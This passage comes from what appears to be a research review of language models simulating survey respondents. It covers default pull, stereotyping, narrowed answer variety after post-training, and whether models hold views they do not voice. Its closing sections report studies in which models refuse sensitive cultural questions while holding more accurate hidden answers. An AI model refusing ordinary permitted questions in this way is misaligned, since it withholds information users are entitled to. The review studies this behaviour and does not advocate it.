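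These hints had much less effect than labels. Without a label, the typical Llama-3.1-70B persona was about 1.5 points from the group's center, while the right-authoritarian label moved the whole group by about seven points on the social axis alone.

Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, offer a cleaner comparison, though on cultural values. They told GPT-3.5 that it was a person who cared above all about individualism or collectivism, then repeated the test with those words removed and only the description left. Agreement with the opposing values dropped by an average of 3.96 points on a nine-point scale when the prompt named the identity, and by 2.52 points when it gave only the description. The description alone had a clear effect, and naming the identity made that effect about one and a half times as large.

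### Rejecting the other side's values

Dong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model with an assigned identity embraces its own side's values or rejects the other side's. In the political part of the study, GPT-3.5 rated six liberal and six conservative statements adapted from the Political Compass on a scale from −3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement).

| Prompt | Liberal statements | Conservative statements |
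|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.15 | −1.52 |
| Democrat | 1.94 | −2.29 |
| Republican | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The Democratic persona did not significantly change agreement with liberal statements, but it lowered agreement with conservative ones. Dong and colleagues call this out-group bias, though the experiment measured only disagreement with the other side's statements, not hostility toward people on that side. The Republican persona lowered agreement with liberal statements by 1.79 points and raised agreement with conservative ones by 1.71.

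The limited range of the response scale affects this result too. In the cultural part of the study, GPT-3.5's rejection of the values opposed to its persona was on average 3.45 times as large as its embrace of the persona's own values. But the model already agreed with both sets of values by default, so agreement had less room to rise than to fall. In English, the individualist persona raised agreement with individualist statements from 7.00 to 8.49, which is 75% of the way to the maximum of 9. It lowered agreement with collectivist statements from 7.37 to 3.41, which is 62% of the way to the minimum of 1. As a share of the available room, the shift toward the persona's own values was slightly larger than the shift away from the opposing ones.

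The simulated Republican agreed about equally with liberal and conservative statements. Dong and colleagues see this as a possible way to neutralize the model's default lean, but it would be a failure for a researcher who wanted realistic Republicans. The model's default lean seems to have influenced the persona's answers. Shor and colleagues found the opposite in simulated polls, where Republicans were overly conservative. The prompt may explain part of the result, because it described a Republican as someone who wants fewer government services and more reliance on the free market, while the statements came from the non-economic part of the test.

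### Personas with unexpected views

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. It tests whether models can play such people, for example a liberal who supports higher military spending. Seven models, all now old, wrote statements in character, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the view assigned in the prompt.

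When the models were given a political identity, 92.5% of their statements supported the assigned view if it was typical of the group, but only 75.9% did if it was unusual. Across all the political, racial and gender identities, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points. When the prompt included a political view but no identity, 91.6% of statements supported the view, so the models could express these views but did so less reliably when given an identity that didn't match.

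When the models failed, they often wrote what a stereotypical member of the group would think. This error can counteract the pull toward a model's default views. For example, if a conservative persona is assigned a liberal view, the stereotype moves a left-leaning model's answer to the right, away from its default. A study that averages over many personas could therefore find little movement toward the default because the two errors partly cancel.

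Models trained on human feedback followed their assigned views 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for models trained only on example answers. The improvement was larger for views typical of liberals and women than for those typical of conservatives and men. The models trained on human feedback also used up to 58% less varied language to describe each persona.

### Do forced choices create the positions?

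In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue that the Political Compass Test can produce political positions that models wouldn't otherwise take. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts that forced the model to choose an option. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In 95% of the invalid replies they examined, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion.

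GPT-3.5's score also changed with the wording of the question. It scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it perceived the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to state its opinion. The differences between wordings were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 map. For 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

Röttger and colleagues then had two models write about the statements in formats such as blog posts. On about a third of the statements, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test mostly disagreed in free text, and the reverse never happened. Most of the changes on economic questions were toward the right, so the multiple-choice test seems to have overstated how left-wing these models are on economics. But a general tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in free text, could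 produce the same result. The free-text prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so they removed the answer options but kept the pressure to choose a side.

Rozado replied that a spinning arrow wouldn't keep pointing the same way across models, tests and repeated runs. In the 2024 study, scores typically varied by about 8% between runs, even though the wording around each question changed at random. This is compatible with what Röttger and colleagues found, because contradictory answers to individual statements can cancel out in the total score. They reworded the questions for two models, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording. Rozado accepts, however, that forcing models to choose an answer is a limitation.

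Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In Rozado's 2025 study, assistants leaned left in free-form policy recommendations, where they had no quiz options to choose from. GPT-4o mini rated the slant of those recommendations, so the result depends on where that model places the center. The study also compared the assistants' wording with speeches in Congress, which didn't require a model to rate slant. The same method produced scores for 48 news outlets that correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of their bias. But Rozado notes that phrases typical of Democrats may simply be more common in everyday English.

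Liu and colleagues found that models were better at expressing the view they had chosen in a multiple-choice survey only 51.5% of the time, so a model's survey answer predicted almost nothing about which views it could write about most reliably. Bernardelle and colleagues cite IssueBench, a 2026 test by Röttger and others based on realistic requests for writing help, which found persistent biases that varied by issue. An assistant's exact position on the political compass, or its answer to a single statement, therefore often depends on the forced-choice format, but the general left lean of assistants does not.

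Forcing a model to choose probably distorts its default answers more than its persona answers. A model may decline to take sides because it is an AI, but that reason doesn't apply when it speaks as a retired athlete or a business owner. In the larger study by Bernardelle and colleagues, the software blocked refusals in every condition, so a default that might have been "no opinion" was recorded as a political position. Part of the measured shift under a persona may therefore be the difference between declining to answer and answering in character.

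## Why persona answers stay close to the default

Tests so far have found that persona answers can stay near the model's default, exaggerate the real group's views, or vary too little. No single mechanism explains all three problems. Researchers have proposed at least four: the traits in a persona carry little information about opinions, training text often describes groups as outsiders see them, post-training concentrates a model's probability on one answer, and post-training gives the assistant opinions that carry over into the characters it plays. These causes can act together, but they should produce different errors.

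### Traits that reveal little about opinions

People who share a few traits still disagree about most things. Suppose a survey sorts people into groups by the traits in a persona prompt. The variance of everyone's answers then has two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

The share that lies between groups is R², the proportion of variance the traits explain. If we know only which group a person belongs to, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is that group's average. The typical distance between a group's average and the population's is

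√R² × standard deviation of everyone's answers

On a yes/no question that splits the population evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, which gives these distances:

| Variance the traits explain | Typical distance of a group from the population average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points |
| 10% | 16 points |
| 72% | 42 points |

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analyzed ten datasets of people's ratings of short texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Their regression separated the effect of the raters' traits from differences between the texts. The traits explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance in ratings, and less than 10% in nine of the ten datasets. The true shares may be somewhat higher because the regression did not include combinations of traits. By contrast, traits, attitudes and habits together explained 72%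 of the variance in Americans' votes for president in 2012.

Hu and Collier then tested whether models, all from 2023 or earlier, could use the information in the traits. They took 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies, paired each with two sets of traits, and had the models answer as 600 real respondents. Personas worked better on questions where the traits predicted people's answers well. Tulu-2-DPO, one of the best of the large models, captured about 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Where the traits explained less than 10% of the variance in people's answers, the models' answers often explained almost none of it.

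They also compared toxicity ratings with and without a persona. The persona helped most when raters disagreed often but only slightly, so the model had to move its rating by about one step. It helped less when human ratings ranged across the whole scale and the model might have had to move its rating from one end to the other to match the persona.

When demographic traits predict answers only weakly, a persona's answers should stay close to the population's average, because the real group's answers do. The simulated group's average would then match the real one, so this closeness isn't default pull. Default pull can arise if the model's estimate of how the group differs from everyone else is also uncertain. Suppose 60% of a population says yes but only 30% of one group does. A model that gives the two figures equal weight will estimate 45% for the group.

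A model with little information about a group falls back on what it takes to be the population's average. Weak information can therefore explain why persona answers move toward that average, but not why they move toward any other point. Default answers are often far from the average, as when GPT-4o's fell near Finland on the world values map. Weak information explains a drift toward such a default only if the model is badly wrong about what most people think.

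A simulated group should vary as much as the real one, even when demographic traits predict answers only weakly. If 55% of a group says yes, "yes" is the best guess for each member, but a simulated sample of 100 members should include about 45 who say no. When traits explain only 10% of the variance in answers, the other 90% is disagreement within groups, and a simulation that gives every member the best guess loses all of it.

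### Groups as outsiders describe them

A model learns what a label such as "Asian person" implies from the text around it. People rarely mention their own race, age or disability when they write, so much of the text containing such labels may come from people outside the group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, argues that models will therefore portray many groups as outsiders imagine them.

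The paper also argues that next-token training reduces variety by rewarding common portrayals over rarer ones. This is less convincing, because next-token training does not by itself make a model give the most common portrayal every time. But the model learns the proportions found in text, not those among people. If most writing about a group repeats a few themes, even a perfectly trained model will repeat them.

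To test whether models portray groups the way outsiders do, the researchers chose groups of Americans defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each question, they collected 100 free-text answers from members of each group and 100 from each model playing that group. The models all dated from 2023. The researchers also had people outside each group imitate its members. They then used six similarity measures to see whether the models' answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the imitations.

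One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Testing four models on six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to the imitations in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The six measures overlap, so the comparisons are not independent. The effect disappeared when the task was to rate or rephrase a text.

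In one clear example of the problem, GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision by explaining that it couldn't see pictures of crowds at the border and relied on sounds and words instead. Replacing labels with names typical of Black men or women often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants. This fits the proposed cause, since people's names often appear with text they wrote.

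The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five answer categories in 100 attempts. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its answers nonsensical before they varied as much as people's. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also gave narrow answers, although its developers had removed moralizing replies from its training examples. This suggests that safety training isn't the only cause of narrowing. But the model had still learned from example answers, so the result doesn't show how a base model would answer.

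Somewhat newer models also overemphasize identity. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,512 model-generated personas with 756 descriptions that 126 Americans wrote of themselves, their values and their daily lives. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V2.5 generated the personas from the participants' traits. Words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "vibrant" were typical of the models' minority personas, while people of every race mostly used words such as "work", "people" and "like". The models emphasized race even when the prompt also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt stated each persona's race, while the survey didn't draw participants' attention to their own.

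Outsiders' portrayals of a group are a good explanation for stereotyped personas, but they should mostly move answers away from the default. Answers could still stay close to it on topics that text about the group rarely mentions, because the label would give the model little information about them. Neither study tests this.

### One preferred answer

Post-training often rewards a model for answers that people prefer and penalizes it for moving too far from the base model. For a multiple-choice question, let b(o) be the base model's probability for an option, r(o) the reward for choosing it and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of this training is

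q(o) ∝ b(o) × exp(r(o) / β)

where ∝ means that we scale the values to add up to one. Suppose the base model gives "yes" a probability of 70% for some persona, and the reward for "yes" is higher than the reward for "no" by 2β. The odds of "yes" are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to about 95%. If both answers earn the same reward, it stays at 70%.

The effect on other personas depends on which answer the reward favors. Suppose the base model gives "yes" only 30% of the time for a second persona. If the reward still favors "yes" by 2β for every persona, "yes" rises to 76% and becomes this persona's most likely answer, which is default pull. If the reward instead favors each persona's most typical answer, "yes" falls to about 5% for the second persona, and the two personas' answers differ much more than they did in the base model. Concentration therefore predicts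 narrowing in both cases, but default pull only when training favors the same answer for every persona.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of post-training on 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, using questions from 20 surveys and experiments. Their score is 100 when a model's answer distribution matches the human one and 0 when it does no better than giving every option equal probability. They sorted the questions by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common.

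Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as human disagreement grew (correlation −0.942) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76–24 split on a yes/no question. On the most divided questions, post-training lowered the score. The correlation appears to use averages over groups of questions, so individual questions will follow the trend less closely.

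Hu and colleagues also estimated that reduced entropy, or less variety in the answers, lowered the post-trained models' scores by 1.74 points, while other improvements, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46. The loss is likely to be larger when a model plays individual respondents, because then it has to produce varied answers. The researchers read the base models' probabilities directly and avoided this need in the post-trained models by asking them to state percentages.

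Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested such draws without any opinions involved. They told models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated the request 200 times. They then measured the distance between the results and the target, where 0 is a perfect match. For OLMo 2, whose developers published every stage of its training, the average distance rose each time:

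| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

More training does not by itself cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on trillions of tokens, few of them instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203. The version trained on instructions scored 0.540. Training with rewards isn't the only cause either, since Mistral 7B got worse after training on example answers alone. The base models were also far from reliable, and all three in the main comparison failed on the two targets with five uneven options.

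Jang and colleagues found the same rigidity in silicon samples. They gave GPT-4o 100 pairings of a persona and a survey question, and ran each pairing 50 times. In 57% of the pairings, the answer never changed. The answers should have varied, because each persona listed only race, sex, age, education, income and party, and so stood for many people who disagree rather than one person with settled views.

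*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of base and post-trained models on opinions. It used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey to simulate the general public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. The models answered in free text, as in an interview, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. In the table, error is the average distance from the human answer distribution, and the gap ratio is the average simulated difference between groups divided by the real one.

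| Model | Error, base | Error, post-trained | Gap ratio, base | Gap ratio, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

Post-training changed the models from understating the differences between groups to exaggerating them. A general pull toward the assistant's default would have made those differences smaller, so it can't have been the main effect here. The results fit much better with post-training concentrating each group's answers on its most typical one. This would also explain why the exaggeration Shor and colleagues found in simulated parties was so common among post-trained models.

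The base models had lower error than the post-trained models, but giving each of the four options the same probability would have done about as well, with an error of 0.271. The base models did clearly better than equal probabilities on a measure that gives credit for near misses, and they ordered the differences between groups more accurately than the post-trained models did. Some of the variety in their answers may still be noise. If 30% of a base model's answers had nothing to do with the persona, the gaps between groups would shrink to 70% of their real size, which is about what the researchers found.

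Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may play an assistant who plays the persona, rather than playing the persona directly. The same assistant would then play every character. They also note a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes all output less varied. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters because an assistant's own opinions could affect every persona it plays.

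### The assistant's own views

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that post-training an assistant to be harmless and honest inevitably gives it left-leaning views. Developers commonly train assistants for both aims, along with helpfulness.

Developers usually take harmlessness to include avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, goals that Hagendorff associates with the left. Work in moral psychology suggests that liberals mainly stress harm and fairness, while conservatives also put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers write guidelines about harm and fairness but don't tell an assistant to honor tradition or authority.

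Honesty is also supposed to push models left, because an honest assistant follows the best evidence, and people who reject expert consensus on climate change or vaccines are more often on the far right. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues, who found that training models to be more truthful increased their left lean. Hagendorff concludes that a left lean is a predictable result of these aims, and that researchers who call it a defect are in effect arguing against alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended.

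The argument assumes that the lean begins in post-training, which Rozado's tests of base models did not settle. The link between harmlessness and left-wing views is also weaker than the argument requires. Hagendorff accepts that current guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity. But developers chose to omit these values and could include them. Even a guideline limited to harm leaves political questions open. For example, both sides of the abortion debate believe they are preventing harm but disagree about who is harmed.

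The argument from honesty applies to questions of fact. Many survey and quiz questions are about priorities, such as whether lower taxes matter more than better public services, and expert consensus can't settle those. When experts do agree, they don't always agree with the left; many economists oppose rent control, for example. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-led governments to lower inequality and better public health. Even if left-wing policies caused those results, an assistant wouldn't necessarily have to endorse those policies to be harmless. It could explain the evidence and leave the choice to the user.

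A left lean is therefore not inevitable. But developers who write similar guidelines and train on similar judgments may well produce assistants with similar politics, which would help explain why models from competing companies lean the same way.

The argument is about the assistant's own answers, so it explains persona answers only if the assistant's views carry over into its characters. If they did, simulated conservatives would be too liberal. GPT-3.5's simulated Republican agreed about equally with liberal and conservative statements, which fits this prediction, but the Republicans in Shor and colleagues' simulated polls were too conservative.

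The best recent test found almost no shift. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 real American adults, and has since been updated to use Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. On 92 questions related to ideology, personas built from demographics were on average only 0.03 standard deviations more liberal than the real people. The average is probably this small partly because liberal personas that were too liberal offset conservative personas that were too conservative, since attitudes had an average correlation with ideology of 0.57 among the personas but only 0.26 among the real people.

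Post-training may have more effect on traits that developers discourage. In SimBench, even the best models often did worse at predicting people's answers to questionnaires about manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies than if they had given every answer equal probability. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training may interfere with these predictions. But the models also predicted joke ratings badly, and GPT-4.1 did unusually well on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so avoidance of certain views can't be the whole explanation. A model may also have learned such answers without giving them.

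### Personas with more information

Adding detail to a persona can help separate these causes. If weak traits are the main problem, a fuller description should make the same post-trained model more accurate. If post-training is the main problem, the added detail should help less, and a base model given the same description should do better than the post-trained model.

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues varied which five facts a persona included (*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026). They chose the facts using survey statistics in some tests and asked the model to choose them in others. They tested six openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families on four surveys from the United States and Germany. From each survey, they used the ten questions with the most agreement among respondents and the ten with the least.

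Facts that correlated strongly with the target answer in the survey worked better than facts the models selected. The correlated facts could include other attitudes as well as demographics, so the result supports the idea that ordinary personas contain too little relevant information. It also suggests that the models were bad at selecting relevant facts. They often selected different ones when given the same request again.

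Models given personas also matched human answers better on divisive questions than on questions where most people agreed, while models without personas did better where people agreed. Some of this may simply come from variety. A model that repeats one answer will match a near-unanimous population and miss a divided one, and any mixture of personas could spread its answers. Fröhling and colleagues compared answers only for the whole population and didn't test randomly chosen facts, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from accurate information about each person.

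Park and colleagues compared simulated and real answers person by person in an updated version of the digital twin interview study mentioned earlier. An AI interviewer spoke with each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours, asking about their life story and views on society. The participants then completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview and counted how often each method matched a person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

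| Information about the person | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| None, always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas did barely better than always choosing the most common answer, mostly because demographics carry little information about how a person will answer. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' real answers to the same questions, so that it could learn how demographics relate to those answers. It still reached only 62.2% with demographics alone, compared with 75.2% with interviews and survey answers.

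For 200 participants, the researchers also ran a simulation with no information about the person, which gave the model's default answers. The demographic persona agreed with these default answers 75% of the time but with the real person only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers added, it agreed with the default 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. Because the model and its post-training were the same in both cases, more information was enough to move the model's answers away from the default and toward the person.

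The extra information also restored some of the missing variety. The standard deviation of answers was 70% of the human figure with demographic personas and 87% with interviews and survey answers. Post-training could still be reducing variety, because a model that always gives the same answer for a given persona can produce a varied sample if the personas are detailed enough to differ from each other. If the personas list only demographics, everyone with the same traits gets the same answer. Concentrated probability therefore reduces variety more when the personas contain little information.

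How much the answers narrow also depends on the model. Park and colleagues report little narrowing when the older GPT-4o was given demographic personas, but Jang and colleagues found that it usually gave the same answer when it played one persona many times. Both results can be true if GPT-4o exaggerates the differences between personas enough to make up for the missing disagreement among people who share the same traits.

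Most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it. Accuracy was 68.7% with bullet-point summaries of the interviews, almost as high as with the full transcripts. With a random 80% of each transcript removed, accuracy was still 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. The interview stated the answer outright in about one in ten cases and gave the model some basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

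Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Personas based on interviews and survey answers predicted their choices no better than personas based on demographics. On average, the simulated choices were closer than the real ones to those that would earn the most. Life stories may reveal too little about how someone treats strangers. The model may also tend to choose the profitable option even when it has more information about the person.

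Another method changes both the persona and the model. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, prompts base models to write life stories with requests such as "Tell me about yourself", then matches the stories to the demographics of a real survey sample. A base model continues each story by answering the survey. Kang reports that this reproduces Pew survey results more closely than earlier persona methods, including for underrepresented groups. With longer, interview-style stories, the simulated partisans also reproduced real partisans' exaggerated beliefs about how the other party sees them. Kang takes this as a sign that the models answer more as members of a group than as outsiders imitating one.

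These life stories are invented and add no facts about the real respondents beyond the demographics used to match them, so the method can't work by supplying better information about individuals. The improvement could come from more varied characters, from text that reads as if a member of the group wrote it, or from using a base model. Kang argues that much of the reported failure of simulated people comes from telling an assistant to play a role. Researchers could test this by giving the same life stories to the base and post-trained versions of one model.

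## Whether the model knows views it does not voice

A model playing a Jordanian may give an answer that few Jordanians would give, either because it has no accurate information about what Jordanians think or because it has that information and doesn't use it in the role. These causes can't be distinguished from a survey score, but they have different remedies. Missing information has to come from new training data or from the prompt, whereas a change of wording might be enough to bring out information the model already has.

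A model knows a group's views only in the sense that some way of questioning it produces an accurate picture of them. If one prompt fails and another succeeds on the same question, the model had the information. If researchers find that every prompt they try fails, the information may be missing, or they may not have found a prompt that works.

### Asking for percentages

One test is to ask a model what share of a group would choose each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tried this on models that are now old, comparing the percentages each model stated with its answer probabilities and with a run of 30 simulated answers. The stated percentages were closer to the human results than either. This difference, which the paper calls a knowledge-to-simulation gap, was larger in Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's models than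 in OpenAI's. The answer probabilities matched the human results poorly, partly because they were concentrated on one or two options.

Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same contrast in newer models. The post-trained models they tested roughly doubled the differences between groups when answering in character, but gave well-calibrated estimates when asked directly for a group's distribution of opinions. Inaccurate information about the groups therefore can't be the main cause of the exaggeration. The study covered only economic opinions, which follow party lines closely in the United States, so the estimates may be less accurate on other subjects.

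A model can accurately estimate how a group would answer and still simulate its members poorly. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that, across six models and three datasets, the answer to which a model gave the highest percentage was often not the one it was most likely to choose itself. Asking a model for percentages therefore doesn't test how well it will play respondents.

The models' training data may also include the published results of the surveys they are estimating. Memorized results are still information in the network, but they may not help with a question that no pollster has asked.

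### Forecasting an answer instead of playing a part

Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether a model does better when it predicts a person's answer than when it plays that person. They used the same 101 World Values Survey questions, four models and 13 language-country pairings as before. The countries were Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Great Britain, Kenya, the United States, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico, Canada, India, Russia and China.

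Each model answered every question under four prompts, all in the local language. The first gave only the question. The others named a country as the user's home, gave the model a persona from that country, or asked how someone from there would answer. This produced 21,008 responses. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of real people, as a percentage of the gap for its default answers in English.

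| Model | Question only | User from the country | Persona | Third-person forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 (9%) | 0.073 (21%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 (6%) | 0.019 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 (16%) | 0.075 (20%) |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 (6%) | 0.034 (11%) |

For GPT-5.4, the calculation is

persona: 0.031 / 0.344 = 9%

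forecast: 0.073 / 0.343 = 21%

The two gaps differ slightly because the model left different questions unanswered under each prompt. Gemini's figures are less comparable because it answered 86% of questions as a persona but only 79% as a forecaster.

Forecasting moved GPT-5.4's answers further from its default than personas did, by 0.261 compared with 0.193. A larger share of that movement, about 28% compared with 16%, brought the answers closer to those of real people. GPT-5.4 and Gemini were more accurate as forecasters than as personas for all 13 pairings, and Qwen was for 11. For Russia, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.012 as a persona and by 0.081 as a forecaster.

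The network, question and country were the same in both cases, so GPT-5.4 had information about Russians that it didn't use when it played one. But the scoring could favor forecasts for another reason. A forecast aims at the typical answer, while a persona could be anyone in the country. If 70% of people say yes, a forecast of "yes" leaves a gap of 0.30. A model that plays randomly chosen citizens leaves an average gap of

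0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

even though it simulates the country perfectly.

GPT-5.4's personas don't fit this explanation. Randomly chosen citizens would differ from the default answer by 0.344 on average, because that is what the original gap measures, but the personas differed from it by only 0.193.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception. It gained 0.019 under both prompts, and its forecasts beat its personas for only seven of the 13 pairings. Either it had little more knowledge of these countries than its personas expressed, or this forecasting prompt failed to elicit it. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer and larger model, closed 64% of the distance to real countries on the cultural map when Daryani and colleagues asked it for percentages. Claude models in general therefore probably don't lack this knowledge, but Sonnet 4.6 still might.

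The forecasting prompt, like the others, ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option that "best matches your view". This may have pulled some forecasts back toward the default.

Much of the remaining gap exists because a single answer cannot match everyone when people disagree, not because the model is pulled toward its defaults. This sets a floor on the gap. If the floor averages 0.20, GPT-5.4 could have closed at most 0.143 of its original 0.343 gap. Its forecasts would have closed about half of that 0.143, and its personas about a fifth. These fractions depend heavily on the assumed floor, but the forecasts' gain remains more than twice the personas'. Besides default pull, the gap left above the floor includes answers that moved too far or in the wrong direction.

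### Answers behind refusals

A model can also refuse to answer. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2025, since revised), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues studied what models would have answered if they had not refused. They tested 26 models on 864 questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, using the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

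When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had given to the answer options at the start of its reply. They scaled these to add up to one and took the average. They scored both these hidden answers and the answers the models gave freely with

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − country's average| / length of the scale

On the sensitive questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 and the freely given ones 0.690. On a four-point scale, the hidden answers missed by an average of 0.85 points and the freely given ones by 0.93. The hidden answers were also closer to the full spread of human answers.

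The difference between refusals and answers was similar, 0.025, when both were responses to the same question, so it did not arise because models refuse different questions from those they answer. Misclassified refusals did not explain it either. Human annotators found that 27% of a sample of supposed refusals contained an answer, but removing the suspect cases raised the difference to 0.030.

The difference between hidden and free answers is still small, and it is based on 29 questions. Reversing the labels on the answer options changed one model's hidden scores by an average of 0.147 per question, about five times that difference. The changes went in both directions, so they may largely cancel out across many questions, but the result for a single question can't show what a model's free answer left out.

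On a wider set of 222 questions that three of the tested models had rated as sensitive, hidden and free answers were equally accurate on average. The hidden answers were still closer to the full spread of human answers, but by less than half as much as on the narrower set. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that models hold back better answers only on the narrow range of topics that safety training targets. The result could instead be fragile, and testing a new set of questions on those topics would help distinguish between the two explanations.

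It is also unclear how much the hidden answers reflect knowledge of particular countries. The researchers found that, for most models, these answers favored the named country's most common response only slightly over the most common responses elsewhere in the region. A model could have produced much of this result from a general association between the region and social conservatism, without any information about how Jordan differs from Lebanon.

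### Suppressed and misrepresented views

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 questions by how often models refused them and how accurate the models were when they answered. They call 11 questions suppressed, because models often refused them but were fairly accurate when they answered. Models readily answered another nine but did so inaccurately, which suggests that the network itself misrepresents the group's views. The models rarely refused the remaining nine and answered them accurately.

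A statistical clustering method also separated the suppressed questions from the misrepresented ones, without a refusal cutoff chosen by the researchers. However, the researchers did choose the line between good and bad answers, and the topics don't divide as neatly as they suggest. They present questions about LGBTQ people as typical of suppression and questions about gender equality as typical of misrepresentation, but average accuracy was 0.58 on both topics. The topics differed in their refusal rates, which were 42% for questions about LGBTQ people and 22% for questions about gender equality.

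Forecasting prompts provide better evidence of suppression. Across all the models, the refusal rate on sensitive questions was 24% when they answered in character and 18% when the prompt asked how an average citizen would respond. For example, OLMo 3 7B, a small model, refused to say whether university matters more for boys than for girls when it answered as a Jordanian. When asked to forecast, it predicted that the average Jordanian would disagree, which matched the actual average.

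Compared with a prompt that named no country, forecasting raised accuracy on the sensitive questions by 0.081 and personas raised it by 0.031. When models still refused, their underlying answers were less accurate than the answers they gave, as one would expect if the forecasting prompt had led models to voice the accurate answers they had been withholding. Base models, which rarely refuse for safety reasons, gained nothing from forecasting. This fits the same explanation, but the support is weaker because base models are also worse at following instructions.

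Forecasts matched each country's average opinion better than personas did, but matched its spread of opinion slightly worse. A model may have learned what most people in a country think and still have no good way to express how much they disagree.

Zahraei and colleagues could also make two models refuse or answer by intervening inside them, which supports the view that refusing is separate from forming an answer. Their other measurements suggest that post-training may also alter the information itself, and they accept that both could happen in the same model.

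Refusals explain missing answers better than they explain why a persona's answers shift toward the model's default, because a refusal leaves no answer to compare with the default. Refusals matter less in some newer models. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones, and its forecasts had the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions.

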